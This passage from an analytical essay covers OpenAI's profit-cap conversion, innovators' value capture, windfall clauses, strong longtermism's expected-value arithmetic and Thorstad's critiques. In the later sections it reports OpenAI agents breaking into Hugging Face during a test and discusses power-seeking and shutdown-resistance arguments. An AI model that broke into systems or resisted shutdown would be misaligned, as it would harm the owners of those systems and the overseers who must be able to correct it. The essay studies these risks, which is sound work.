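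Two adjustments favour OpenAI. Mowshowitz thinks Levine's estimate was already too low when Levine made it, and investors have put in more money since, so the caps probably totalled more than $272 billion. If the caps also rose by 20% a year, $272 billion would grow to about $1.7 trillion after 10 years. The nonprofit would then do better under the caps only if OpenAI was worth more than $2.3 trillion.

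For the estimate in the last row of the table, Mowshowitz quotes Lovely, who credits the economist Anton Korinek with calculating that AGI could be worth between $1.25 quadrillion and $71 quadrillion worldwide. Even the low figure is more than a decade of world output. With Korinek's assumptions about OpenAI's share, Lovely writes, the company would be worth $30.9 trillion, and nearly all of that would have gone to the nonprofit under the caps. Mowshowitz calls the calculation "deeply silly", partly because extra profits become less useful as they grow. The width of the range is also a reason for doubt, since the top is 57 times the bottom. But if the $30.9 trillion comes from the low end, OpenAI would capture only about 2.5% of the value of AGI, which is a modest assumption by the standards of this debate.

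OpenAI presents the change as a gain. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, stresses that the nonprofit now has a path to large resources before AGI arrives, and announces an initial $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. Under the caps, the nonprofit might have waited decades and received nothing. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of Mowshowitz's post added that OpenAI can grow faster with ordinary shares, so the nonprofit may have a smaller share of a more valuable company. This is possible, but if a fair share was 50%, as Mowshowitz thinks, OpenAI would have to become about 1.9 times as valuable as it would otherwise have been for the nonprofit's 26% to be worth as much.

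Mowshowitz replies that OpenAI could have offered uncapped shares to new investors and kept the caps on old investments. He says that past investors, including Microsoft, received hundreds of billions for nothing. This is an exaggeration in Microsoft's case, since by his own account it gave up its power to object to the conversion and its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

None of these sums includes the value of the nonprofit's control of OpenAI. Rose Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law, told 80,000 Hours that the nonprofit's position of influence over AI research was rare and that no amount of money could really compensate for losing it. Mowshowitz was fairly pleased with the new safety powers. He wrote that they matter more than the Foundation's share of the profits if they last and the Foundation uses them wisely, but he doubts that they will last.

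### What innovators usually keep

The cap dispute is about how to divide OpenAI's profits, while the capture claim is about how much of AI's value would become profit for anyone. Historically, innovators have kept very little of the value they created. The economist William Nordhaus, in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), estimated that American innovators between 1948 and 2001 kept about 2% of the social value of their innovations. Customers got most of the rest through lower prices and better products.

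Two numbers produce this result. Nordhaus estimated that innovators capture about 7% of the benefit at first, and that this share then shrinks by about 20% a year as competitors copy them. Society, meanwhile, goes on enjoying the innovation. If a is the initial share, k the yearly rate at which it shrinks, and r the rate at which one discounts future benefits, a simple version of the calculation is

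innovator's share = a × r ÷ (r + k)

With a = 7%, k = 20% and a discount rate of 9%, the answer is 2.2%.

Two per cent of Korinek's low estimate would still be $25 trillion, but the other 98% of the value would go to people who never owned a share in an AI company, which is nearly the opposite of capturing the light cone. The 2% figure is also an average over the whole economy, and some firms have certainly captured a much larger share.

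So far AI developers look like ordinary innovators with close competitors. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, reported in 2026 that the leader on its index of model capabilities changes frequently, and that the best open models, which anyone can download, are only a few months behind the best closed ones. Open models that are nearly as good limit how much developers can charge for closed ones.

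Revenue has been just as unstable. Merchant reported that OpenAI expected annualised revenue of $3.4 billion in 2024 and Anthropic $850 million, which gave OpenAI 80% of their combined total. In August 2026 The Business Times put OpenAI's annualised revenue above $40 billion, and Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's above $65 billion. On those figures OpenAI's share had fallen to about 38%. Axios then reported in September, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI was close to $70 billion. OpenAI's fourfold lead over Anthropic disappeared in two years, though these figures are rough and leave out Google and all other companies.

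### Why a runaway lead could be different

This is good evidence about the current AI market, but both of Nordhaus's numbers could change if one developer gained the kind of runaway lead described in the previous section. Profits shrink because competitors catch up, which they would never do if they fell further behind every month. In the formula, k would then drop to zero, and the innovator would permanently keep its full initial share. If that share were 7%, it would be more than three times the historical average.

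The initial share could rise as well. A firm that invents a better engine has to sell it to carmakers, who keep much of the benefit, but a firm whose AI could do every job might make the cars itself. If it captured half of the benefit at first and nobody ever caught up, it would keep half forever.

The short leads that Epoch measures don't rule this out either, since even a few months could be decisive if growth became fast enough. But nobody has observed growth that fast, and competitors have usually caught up with past innovators.

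### Promises made in advance

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a more general version of OpenAI's promise in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). An AI developer would commit in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever became extremely large relative to the world economy. Profits on that scale seem unlikely to any particular firm, so the promise costs little to sign and may earn some goodwill. O'Keefe and his colleagues argued that American company law would allow directors to make this commitment.

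Suppose, using invented terms, that a firm promises 20% of any yearly profit above 1% of world output, and that world output is $120 trillion. The threshold is then $1.2 trillion. The firm would owe nothing on a profit of $1 trillion, but on a profit of $3 trillion it would owe 20% of the $1.8 trillion above the threshold, or $360 billion.

OpenAI's cap compared each investor's return with the original investment, so it could affect early investors while the company was still fairly ordinary in size. A windfall clause is based on the whole firm's size relative to the world economy, which is closer to what Altman was worried about. It also takes only part of the excess profits, which investors might find easier to accept. If every leading developer signed one, none would be at a disadvantage in raising money, and OpenAI's best argument against its own cap would be much weaker.

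OpenAI's experience suggests how a windfall clause might fail. Promising to share very large profits costs a firm little while those profits seem unlikely, but the expected cost rises as the firm succeeds. By then, the people who would have to pay are richer, have better lawyers and control something that governments want. OpenAI's cap lasted six years and ended before the company had earned the kind of profits it was meant for. Two attorneys general had the power to object, but they used it to bargain over control rather than to save the cap. A windfall clause would need someone outside the firm with the right to enforce it and a reason not to settle.

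A commenter on Lovely's post argued that if OpenAI controlled a superintelligence, its leaders could send the money wherever they liked, regardless of its contracts. Another replied that investors have a more limited AGI in mind, whose owners would still have to obey the courts. A windfall clause can work only if that is true. That case is still worth preparing for, since a firm could earn trillions of dollars a year long before it could defy the courts.

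A newer organisation, the Windfall Trust, is working on who should receive the money. It wants to build an international institution to support people whose jobs AI replaces. It will need developers or governments to commit the funds, preferably while they are still unsure whether they will ever have to pay.

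## The expected-value argument for putting the far future first

A profit cap or a windfall clause would mostly help people who are alive when the money arrives. Strong longtermists think almost everyone with a stake in AI has not been born yet, and that today's most important decisions should mainly serve those people.

### The premises

An early defence of this view is a doctoral thesis in philosophy, Beckstead's *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). From a global perspective, Beckstead argued, what matters most is to do what is best in expectation for the path our descendants follow over the coming millions of years or longer. The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, set out to make the argument more rigorous. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

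1. The expected number of future people is enormous.
2. A benefit counts for just as much if it comes later.
3. When outcomes are uncertain, the value of an option is its expected value, or something close to it.
4. Some options available now improve the far future's expected value by much more than anyone could improve the next 100 years.
5. Therefore, in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are best mainly because of their effects on the far future.
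6. When a great deal is at stake, and one of the best options requires no serious wrongdoing and little sacrifice, people ought to choose one of the best options.
7. The most important decisions people face today are like that.
8. Therefore, in those decisions, people ought to do what is best, or nearly best, for the far future.

"The most important decisions" are about how a society or a donor spends money that could go to any cause, and which career a person chooses. Strong longtermism can be true even if the far future is irrelevant to most everyday choices.

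Premise 1 matters because, according to Beckstead, the importance of shaping the future rises roughly in proportion to the expected population, though he calls some of the assumptions behind the wider argument "admittedly debatable".

The argument depends heavily on premise 2. Suppose that 10 billion people live in each century for the next million years, for a total of 10¹⁴ lives. If a life counted for 1% less with each year of delay, all the lives after the first hundred years would together count for about as much as 4 billion lives today. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest discount of this kind would defeat their argument. They say that nearly all moral philosophers reject such discounting, but that economists are more divided. In a survey they cite, 38% of economists who study the subject agreed that this discount rate should be zero.

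Premise 4 would fail if the effects of every present action faded. Greaves and MacAskill point to extinction and AI lock-in as exceptions, and their argument needs only one option that works. If no current project qualified, a government could fund research to find one, or save the money until one appeared. That is a good reply for a government that can wait, but it is much less useful to a laboratory that must decide this year whether to train a model.

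### From the best option to the required one

Line 5 is an axiological claim, about which options are best, and line 8 is a deontic claim, about what people ought to do. An option can be best without being obligatory. It might be best overall if a nurse spent her entire holiday treating patients for free, but most people think she doesn't have to.

Premise 6 connects the two claims. Greaves and MacAskill call this part of their case the stakes-sensitivity argument. If an epidemic broke out while the nurse was away, most people would think she ought to come back, because her freedom to do as she likes counts for less when many lives are at risk. They also point out that wartime governments can ask people to give up luxuries, live apart from their families and even risk their lives. Someone can accept premise 6 and still hold that torture is always wrong, since the premise doesn't apply to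 serious wrongdoing.

Premise 7 is most plausible for a donor who has already decided how much to give, because switching charities costs the donor nothing extra. How much people should give in total is less clear, and Greaves and MacAskill claim only that rich societies are nowhere near any reasonable limit.

Some philosophers reject premise 6 because they don't think tiny benefits to a huge number of people add up to a duty. By the figures below, a $100 donation would improve each future person's prospects by about one part in a trillion. Greaves and MacAskill answer that a Briton who joined the army in the Second World War also did very little for any particular person, yet plausibly had a duty to fight. They concede that the comparison is incomplete because the recruit wasn't passing up a chance to save many identifiable people. A donor who chooses AI safety over malaria nets isn't quite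 doing that either, because nobody can tell in advance which children the nets will save.

### What $100 would buy

Greaves and MacAskill test premise 4 by comparing the far-future benefits of several projects with the near-term benefits of malaria nets. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, had estimated that nets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of a catastrophe as bad as human extinction or worse. They also assume that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. Multiplying the two gives a cut in risk of 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. A billion dollars is ten million times $100, so

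lives per $100 = N × P × f ÷ 10⁷

where N is the expected number of future lives, P is the probability of catastrophe, and f is the share of catastrophes that $1 billion would prevent. With N = 10²⁴, this comes to 10²⁴ × 0.001 × 0.01 ÷ 10⁷, or 10¹² lives. Strictly speaking, the $100 does as much good as saving a trillion lives, since most of the benefit is that people get to live at all, or live better.

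They consider 10²⁴ a cautious estimate of N, because even a tiny chance of settling the galaxy would make the average much higher. For readers who distrust such scenarios, they repeat the calculation with 10¹⁸ and with 10¹⁴, the latter on the assumption that people never leave Earth and digital minds never exist.

| $100 spent on | Lives if N = 10²⁴ | Lives if N = 10¹⁸ | Lives if N = 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
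| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Malaria nets (near-term benefits only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

With 10²⁴ future lives, everything beats malaria nets. With 10¹⁴, only AI does, by a factor of 4,000. Greaves and MacAskill's claim that the argument works even for a small future therefore depends on AI, for which they have the weakest evidence. (NASA's early asteroid survey would also have beaten nets, by a factor of two, but NASA has already spent that money.)

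### Where the cost-effectiveness figure comes from

Greaves and MacAskill say that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on how much AI safety work achieves. Their 0.1% for P is a deliberately low reading of expert opinion. Their 1% for f is their own estimate, which they don't derive from anything.

The estimate also depends on when it was made. When they wrote, the only major foundation focused on AI risk spent under $30 million a year on it, so $1 billion would have covered more than 33 years of its grants. Early money can go to the most promising work, so later money usually achieves less. They say they aren't sure whether strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects.

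Tarsney's pessimistic figure for existential risk in general, 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ per $1 million, is 500,000 times lower than Greaves and MacAskill's rate for AI. With his figure, $100 would save 0.0002 lives if N is 10¹⁴, which is far fewer than the same amount spent on bed nets would save. If N is 10¹⁸, it would save two lives, far more than bed nets would.

Greaves and MacAskill give an example of numbers that would defeat the argument. If N is 10¹⁴ and both P and f are 0.001%, then $100 spent on AI saves 0.001 lives, and nets are 25 times better. They call this combination unreasonable, but admit that this is contentious. They are probably right about P, since very few experts would put the risk that low. An f of 0.001% is easier to believe, but if only f is that low and P is 0.1%, $100 spent on AI saves 0.1 lives, which is more than nets would save.

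The argument can hold even if the spending achieves far less than expected, but it fails if the spending does more harm than good. Safety research, for example, might make AI products more reliable and therefore more profitable, which could speed up a dangerous race. Greaves and MacAskill think it "overly pessimistic" to suppose that such work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. That seems fair for safety research as a whole, but it is weak evidence about any particular project.

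The comparison also leaves out any effect bed nets have on the far future. In the calculation with 10¹⁴ lives, nets would match AI safety if each life saved also improved the odds of a good long-run future by one in 25 billion, an effect too small to measure. Greaves and MacAskill accept that nets might be the best way to help the far future, though they consider it unlikely. If they were, strong longtermism would still be true, but it would recommend nets.

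### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

The best-known estimate is Toby Ord's personal judgement, in *The Precipice* (2020), that there is a one in ten chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years. Greaves and MacAskill cited a survey of 352 AI researchers whose median answer was 5%.

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 and published its fourth round in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 5% in 2023. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because some respondents gave very high numbers.

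The doubling may be less dramatic than it sounds. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. The median would have dropped below 10% if another 2% of them had chosen a lower number. The spread of answers is more informative. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania notes that a quarter of the answers were at or below 1% and a quarter were at or above 25%, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

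The survey's low response rate is another reason for caution. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample. The answers also depended heavily on wording. Respondents gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but put the date for automating every occupation at 2098. The two events sound almost the same, and Portfolio says the survey's organisers can't fully explain the 56-year gap.

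The answers date from December 2024, before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in 2026, as Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* recounts. Several well-known researchers have since given their views. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. He added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that an Anthropic safety researcher put the chance above 10% over the same period. Paul Christiano gave no number, but *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of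 irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports another 10% estimate, from more than 270 experts consulted by the MIT AI Risk Initiative. This one is the chance of over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years, unless there are more safeguards. Losing $100 billion must be far more likely than everyone dying, so it is odd that both get about the same estimate. People may often use 10% just as a round number for something unlikely but very worrying.

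Even so, if a figure anywhere near 10% is right, the argument hardly needs the far future. With P at 10% and f still at Greaves and MacAskill's 1%, and counting only the eight billion people alive now, it would cost $125 to save a life if the catastrophe would kill all of them. That is 32 times better than nets. At their original 0.1% for P, it would cost $12,500 to save a life, and nets would be the better buy. The cost per life is the same for both when the chance of catastrophe is about 0.3%. This calculation overstates the benefit, because the survey's 10% includes futures in which people lose power but survive. It also relies on the same unsupported 1%. If $1 billion prevented only 0.01% of catastrophes, nets would again do more for people alive today, and the case for AI spending would again depend on counting future generations.

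### What one donor, laboratory or law can change

Even when P is large, a single act may change it very little. The assumptions in this table are invented, except for the donor's rate, which comes from Greaves and MacAskill.

| Act | Assumptions | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|
| A donor gives $10,000 | $1 billion cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| A laboratory halves the risk from its own systems | Total risk is 10% and a fifth of it comes from this laboratory, but less careful rivals undo nine-tenths of the gain | 1 in 1,000 |
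| A country passes a safety law | Total risk is 10% and the law removes a twentieth of it | 1 in 200 |
| One campaigner works for that law | The campaigner has a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference | 1 in 200 million |

With 10¹⁴ future lives, the donor's gift would still be worth 10,000 lives in expectation. But the donor would almost certainly achieve nothing, which makes some people doubt that expected value is the right guide at such odds. This doubt doesn't apply to a legislator with a realistic chance of passing the law.

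P and f also affect each other. If AI safety turns out to be fairly easy, the risk might be 1%, and $1 billion might prevent a tenth of it, for a gain of 0.1 percentage points. If safety is extremely hard, the risk might be 90%, and the same money might prevent only one catastrophe in 10,000, for a gain of 0.009 percentage points, about one-eleventh as much. A higher estimate of the danger is a reason to spend more only if people can still reduce that danger.

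Low estimates have a similar problem. A commenter on Hanania's article suggested that some optimists probably give low estimates because they expect governments to ban AI or restrict it heavily. If so, their forecasts are not an argument against regulation, because the forecasts depend on it.

The decision-maker also has to know which action to choose. One commenter on the EA Forum post *strong longtermism is simply correct* objected that knowing some actions have enormous expected value isn't enough, because people have to estimate the value of a specific action, including the likely error in the estimate. The objection is fair, especially since the project that looks best out of a hundred is often one whose benefits somebody has overestimated.

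### How defenders have revised the case

Defenders of strong longtermism have become more careful about its scope. In the 2019 draft of their paper, Greaves and MacAskill wrote that in the first instance people can often "simply ignore" an action's nearer effects. The 2021 version drops that line and limits strong longtermism to the most important decisions. Its main comparison counts only far-future benefits that are available without net harm in the near future.

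Greaves and MacAskill also tried to rely less on speculative technology. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, they and Thornley showed that a 0.1% chance of humanity lasting a billion years is enough to give 10¹⁴ expected people. At 10 billion lives per century, a billion years would contain 10¹⁷ lives, and a thousandth of that is 10¹⁴.

In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (2023), later a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad 2025), a collection by supporters and critics, Greaves and Tarsney argue that the standard case proves less than many longtermists believe. It supports at most a minimal view, that in a few kinds of decision, a little more spending on a few risks would now do a great deal of good. The expansive view is that the far future determines the value of nearly every choice, and will continue to do so for decades even if society spends much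 more on it. Greaves and Tarsney don't decide between the two. On the minimal view, the AI calculation can support another billion dollars for safety research without having any bearing on how a government should run its hospitals.

Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, suggest that the standard case may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. Greaves and MacAskill had already made a similar point. People wear bicycle helmets to avoid risks of dying smaller than one in 100,000, so they already take seriously the odds facing a society that spends $1 billion to cut a risk by that amount, while the donor's one in ten billion has few everyday parallels.

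Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, argue that in standard models of population growth, preventing extinction is not uniquely valuable. They explain that the usual argument for its unique value assumes that the population would at least partly recover from any lesser disaster. Suppose that a disaster kills a tenth of humanity, in a future that would otherwise contain 10¹⁴ lives. If the population recovers within two centuries, at most about two billion future lives are lost, a tiny fraction of the loss from extinction. If the population stays a tenth smaller permanently, 10¹³ are lost. Such a disaster would then matter as much as extinction if it were ten times as likely, and a longtermist would have good reason to spend money on preventing AI accidents that nobody expects to kill everyone.

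## How continuing risk shrinks the estimate

Greaves and MacAskill count all the lives that humanity can expect to have afterwards as the benefit of preventing a catastrophe this century. That number depends on how dangerous later centuries will be, since preventing a catastrophe in 2050 gains little if another one ends humanity in 2150. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad uses this point to object to astronomical estimates. He argues that people who think humanity is in great danger usually have less reason, not more, to think that reducing the danger has astronomical value.

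### A risk that never goes away

Thorstad starts with a model he takes from Ord. Every century that humanity survives is worth v, every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing of value happens after extinction. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − r, two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

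If the risk is 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries, however many stars are within reach, while at 0.1% it is worth 999 centuries.

Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks as they were. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it brings v for the century itself, plus v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, which add up to v/r. So

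gain = fr × v/r = fv

Because r cancels out, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains a tenth of one century's value, whether the risk is high or low. If the risk is 20% per century, the cut is two percentage points and surviving is worth five centuries of value. If the risk is 2%, the cut is 0.2 points and surviving is worth 50 centuries. At 10 billion lives per century, the gain is still a billion lives, but even removing this century's risk completely would gain no more than one century's value.

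Pessimism about risk lowers the estimate more when cuts in risk are measured in percentage points. A one-point cut is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%.

The model assumes that all centuries are equally valuable, which seems wrong if humanity is going to spread through space. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by 10% if later centuries are worth more, measured in multiples of the present century's value.

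| Value of the nth century from now | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Grows in proportion to n | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Grows as n² | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| Grows as n³ | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

The last row describes settlers who spread in all directions at a constant speed, as in Tarsney's model. Growth can make the gain astronomical, but only if the risk is low. If the risk is 20% per century, most of the growth happens after humanity has probably died out.

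Lowering the risk in every future century helps less than one might expect. If the risk is 20% per century, an act that somehow lowered it by a tenth forever, to 18%, would gain just over half a century's value. Lowering it by nine-tenths, to 2%, would gain 45 centuries' value.

### Other dangers and smaller populations

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applied similar reasoning to published estimates, including Bostrom's 2013 claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives, because 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸. That cut is harder to achieve than it sounds. The 10¹⁶ lives require humanity to last ten million centuries, and even a one-in-100-million chance of that requires a constant risk below about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15–20%, roughly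 100,000 times that limit.

Thorstad also objected to estimates that consider only one danger. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had calculated what the world would gain if $250 billion cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1% in every century. In their most favourable case, a year of life would cost 12.5 cents. If humanity faces a total risk of 20% per century, Thorstad's correction raises the cost to $50, or to $250 if the money reduces biological risk only in the present century. He puts the cost for the best global health charities at about $100 per year of life.

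AI safety does better in the same calculation, because people assume a much larger risk from AI. Suppose the total risk is 20% per century forever, half of this century's risk comes from AI, and $1 billion prevents 1% of AI catastrophes this century, as Greaves and MacAskill guess. The money cuts this century's total risk by a tenth of a percentage point. At that level of continuing risk, surviving this century leads to an expected five more centuries, each with 10 billion lives. The $1 billion therefore saves an expected 50 million lives at $20 each, compared with $4,000 per life for malaria nets.

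With continuing risk, the estimate falls far below a trillion lives per $100, but AI safety is still 200 times as cost-effective as bed nets. It would be twice as cost-effective even if $1 billion prevented only 0.01% of AI catastrophes. Thorstad accepts that some efforts to reduce risk may be worth their cost for the benefits to people alive today alone, and his objection does little to weaken the case for those efforts.

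He also corrects for birth rates. Most demographers expect the world's population to peak this century at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then fall. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. MacAskill has used a figure about two million times larger for the number of future people if humanity stays on Earth.

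Projecting birth rates over many centuries is bold, and AI could make the projection wrong. Thorstad points out that digital minds programmed to value expansion would be far more likely than humans to fill the available space. The largest estimates therefore depend on digital minds wanting to multiply as well as being conscious.

### The time of perils

Thorstad sees one promising way for a pessimist to defend the astronomical result, which is to argue that the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan used the term "time of perils" for the period when a civilisation has gained the power to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control that power.

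Suppose that the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then falls permanently to 0.01%. Once it has fallen, the future is worth 9,999 centuries. A 10% cut in this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it by two percentage points. Humanity then has an 80% chance of surviving the second dangerous century, so the gain is about

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 9,999v ≈ 160v

The same cut gains only 0.1v if the danger never ends. The table, from *High risk, low reward*, shows how the gain depends on how long the dangerous period lasts and how much risk remains afterwards.

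| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

(In one place Thorstad's text attaches the 160 centuries to a later risk of 0.1%, but his own formula gives 16 for that.)

The estimate stays large only if the danger ends soon and almost completely. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend with someone who faces the same odds every day for a year. The first person should spend heavily on surviving the weekend, while the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time left.

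If the dangerous period is short, however, a high estimate of current risk no longer weakens the case for reducing it. The gain from a given percentage cut is roughly proportional to r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹, where r is the risk per century and N is the number of dangerous centuries. This gain rises with r until r reaches 1/N. If the danger lasts two centuries, a 10% cut is worth more when the risk is 40% per century than when it is 20%.

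### Whether the danger will pass

Sagan and Musk argue that settling other planets would protect humanity. Thorstad agrees that it would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but natural risks make up very little of the one-in-six total existential risk that Ord estimates for this century. Most of the rest comes from engineered diseases and AI, and a colony on Mars would offer little protection against either. Settlements many light-years away would have real protection, since they might get years of warning. But spreading that far would take millennia, and by then the gain would have shrunk to almost nothing.

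Space settlement helps most when disasters strike each world separately. With ten self-sufficient worlds and an independent 20% risk on each per century, the chance of losing all ten in the same century is about one in ten million. If there is also a 1% chance per century of something that kills everyone everywhere, the total risk can't fall below 1%, and a 10% cut in today's risk is worth at most 1.6 centuries. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) disputes Thorstad's treatment of space but shares the worry behind it, writing that without "a real game-changer, in the long run we're stuffed".

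Sagan and Ord also hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad objects that neither explains how this would reduce risk so far or so fast. Risk would have to fall by a factor of 2,000 to go from 20% to 0.01%. He considers the case where all countries act as one under a world government. That government would represent 20 times as many people as a country with 5% of the world's population, so by his reasoning it should care at most 20 times as much about human extinction. It would represent less than seven times as many people as India or China, each of which has over 15%.

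Later generations would also have to stay wise. Thorstad calculates that if the target is a risk of one in a million per century and this generation runs a risk of one in ten, it has taken as much risk as the target allows for 100,000 generations.

In Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 economic model, risk may rise for several centuries and then fall towards zero. As people get richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose by dying, so a sensible society moves workers from producing goods to improving safety. Thorstad considers this argument among the best.

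Thorstad replies that risk in this model comes from consumption, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technology, and safety research produces new technology too. For example, a machine that can deflect an asteroid away from Earth can also deflect one towards it. Aschenbrenner's result also requires society to divide its resources optimally. But even the largest country would bear only part of the loss from a global catastrophe, so each country has a reason to leave spending on safety to others.

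### Whether AI ends the danger or prolongs it

None of these replies deals with AI. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) claims only that the arguments that don't appeal to AI are too weak. In *High risk, low reward*, he leaves AI to a footnote because the topic raises too many questions for one paper. This is a large omission because many longtermists consider AI both the greatest existential risk and the most likely way to reduce such risk.

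The argument that risk could eventually become low is that humanity may have to build superhuman AI safely only once. If it succeeded, AI could watch for new diseases, enforce treaties and help to keep later AI systems under control. Suppose that this transition carries a 10% risk of extinction, and that the risk afterwards is 0.01% per century. Cutting the 10% risk by a tenth, to 9%, would then add about 100 centuries to humanity's expected future.

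But the danger might come from a series of events rather than one. If several companies and countries keep building stronger systems, each new generation could fail in its own way, and AI could also help people design weapons. Faster progress shortens the dangerous period without necessarily reducing the total risk. If AI squeezed five centuries' worth of dangerous inventions into 50 years, and each century's worth carried a 20% risk, humanity would still have only a 33% chance of surviving them all.

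People alive now would have more influence in that case, because they would live through the whole period. Cutting all five risks by 10% would gain about 430 centuries, compared with 82 for cutting only the first.

AI therefore makes the time of perils more plausible, but whoever keeps the risk at 0.01% per century for a million years has to stop everyone else from building anything that could end the world. That control is most of what lock-in requires, and like lock-in, it could fail if the AI systems in charge changed their goals. If they had a one-in-10,000 chance each year of changing them disastrously, the risk would be about 1% per century, and the 160 centuries would shrink to 1.6.

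The estimate stays large even if the time of perils hypothesis is probably false. Suppose somebody thinks there is only a one-in-1,000 chance that the risk will fall after two centuries, but that it would then fall to one in ten million. If the risk does fall, a 10% cut in this century's risk would gain 160,000 centuries, so the cut is still worth 160 centuries on average. Thorstad shows that the astronomical result depends on the hypothesis. To refute that result, he would have to show that the hypothesis is extremely improbable, or that people shouldn't let such small chances guide them.

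### If the argument for AI risk is weaker than it looks

Thorstad also questions how dangerous AI is. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, June 2026) examines the argument that AI systems with almost any goal will seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad replies that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he has other values too. Anyone predicting a catastrophe has to show that AI systems would want power badly enough to disempower humanity for it.

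Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to support the argument with mathematics in 2021. They proved that for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, an agent does better by keeping its options open. An agent that lets people shut it down has no options left. Thorstad imagines replacing the "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. By the same theorem, most agents should prefer to go there. If they would, the problem of agents resisting shutdown has an easy solution. But if a clever agent would see that Dreamland is much the same as being off, then counting options doesn't predict what it will do.

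The reply is a good objection to treating the theorem as a forecast, but his evidence from real systems is much weaker. He asked GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused. A refusal in conversation is weak evidence of what a system will do when it can act for itself. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face presumably knew that breaking into other people's computers is wrong. Their attack was still far less extreme than trying to rule the world.

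Thorstad concludes that if longtermists rely on AI as the leading existential risk, weaker arguments for that risk make poverty, health and climate change relatively more attractive causes. But his own earlier model also implies that lower AI risk would strengthen the case for preventing other catastrophes, even as it weakened the case for AI safety. Ord estimates the total risk at one in six, including one in ten from AI. Without AI, the total falls to about 7%, and if both levels were to last, surviving the century would be worth about 14 centuries instead of six. Reducing the risk of a pandemic by one percentage point would then be worth more than twice as much.

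### Whether people alive now are so influential

Even if the danger passes, the people who decide how the future goes may not be alive yet. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "We live during the hinge of history". MacAskill (2020) argues in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that this is quite unlikely.

He measures how influential a time is by how much good one can expect to do by spending a given amount directly at that time rather than investing it. Money invested at 5% a year grows to about 17,000 times the original amount in 200 years. Even with a 36% chance that humanity dies out first, it grows on average to about 11,000 times the original amount. So even if strong longtermism is true, most spending on the far future today could be a mistake, because later people could do more with the money.

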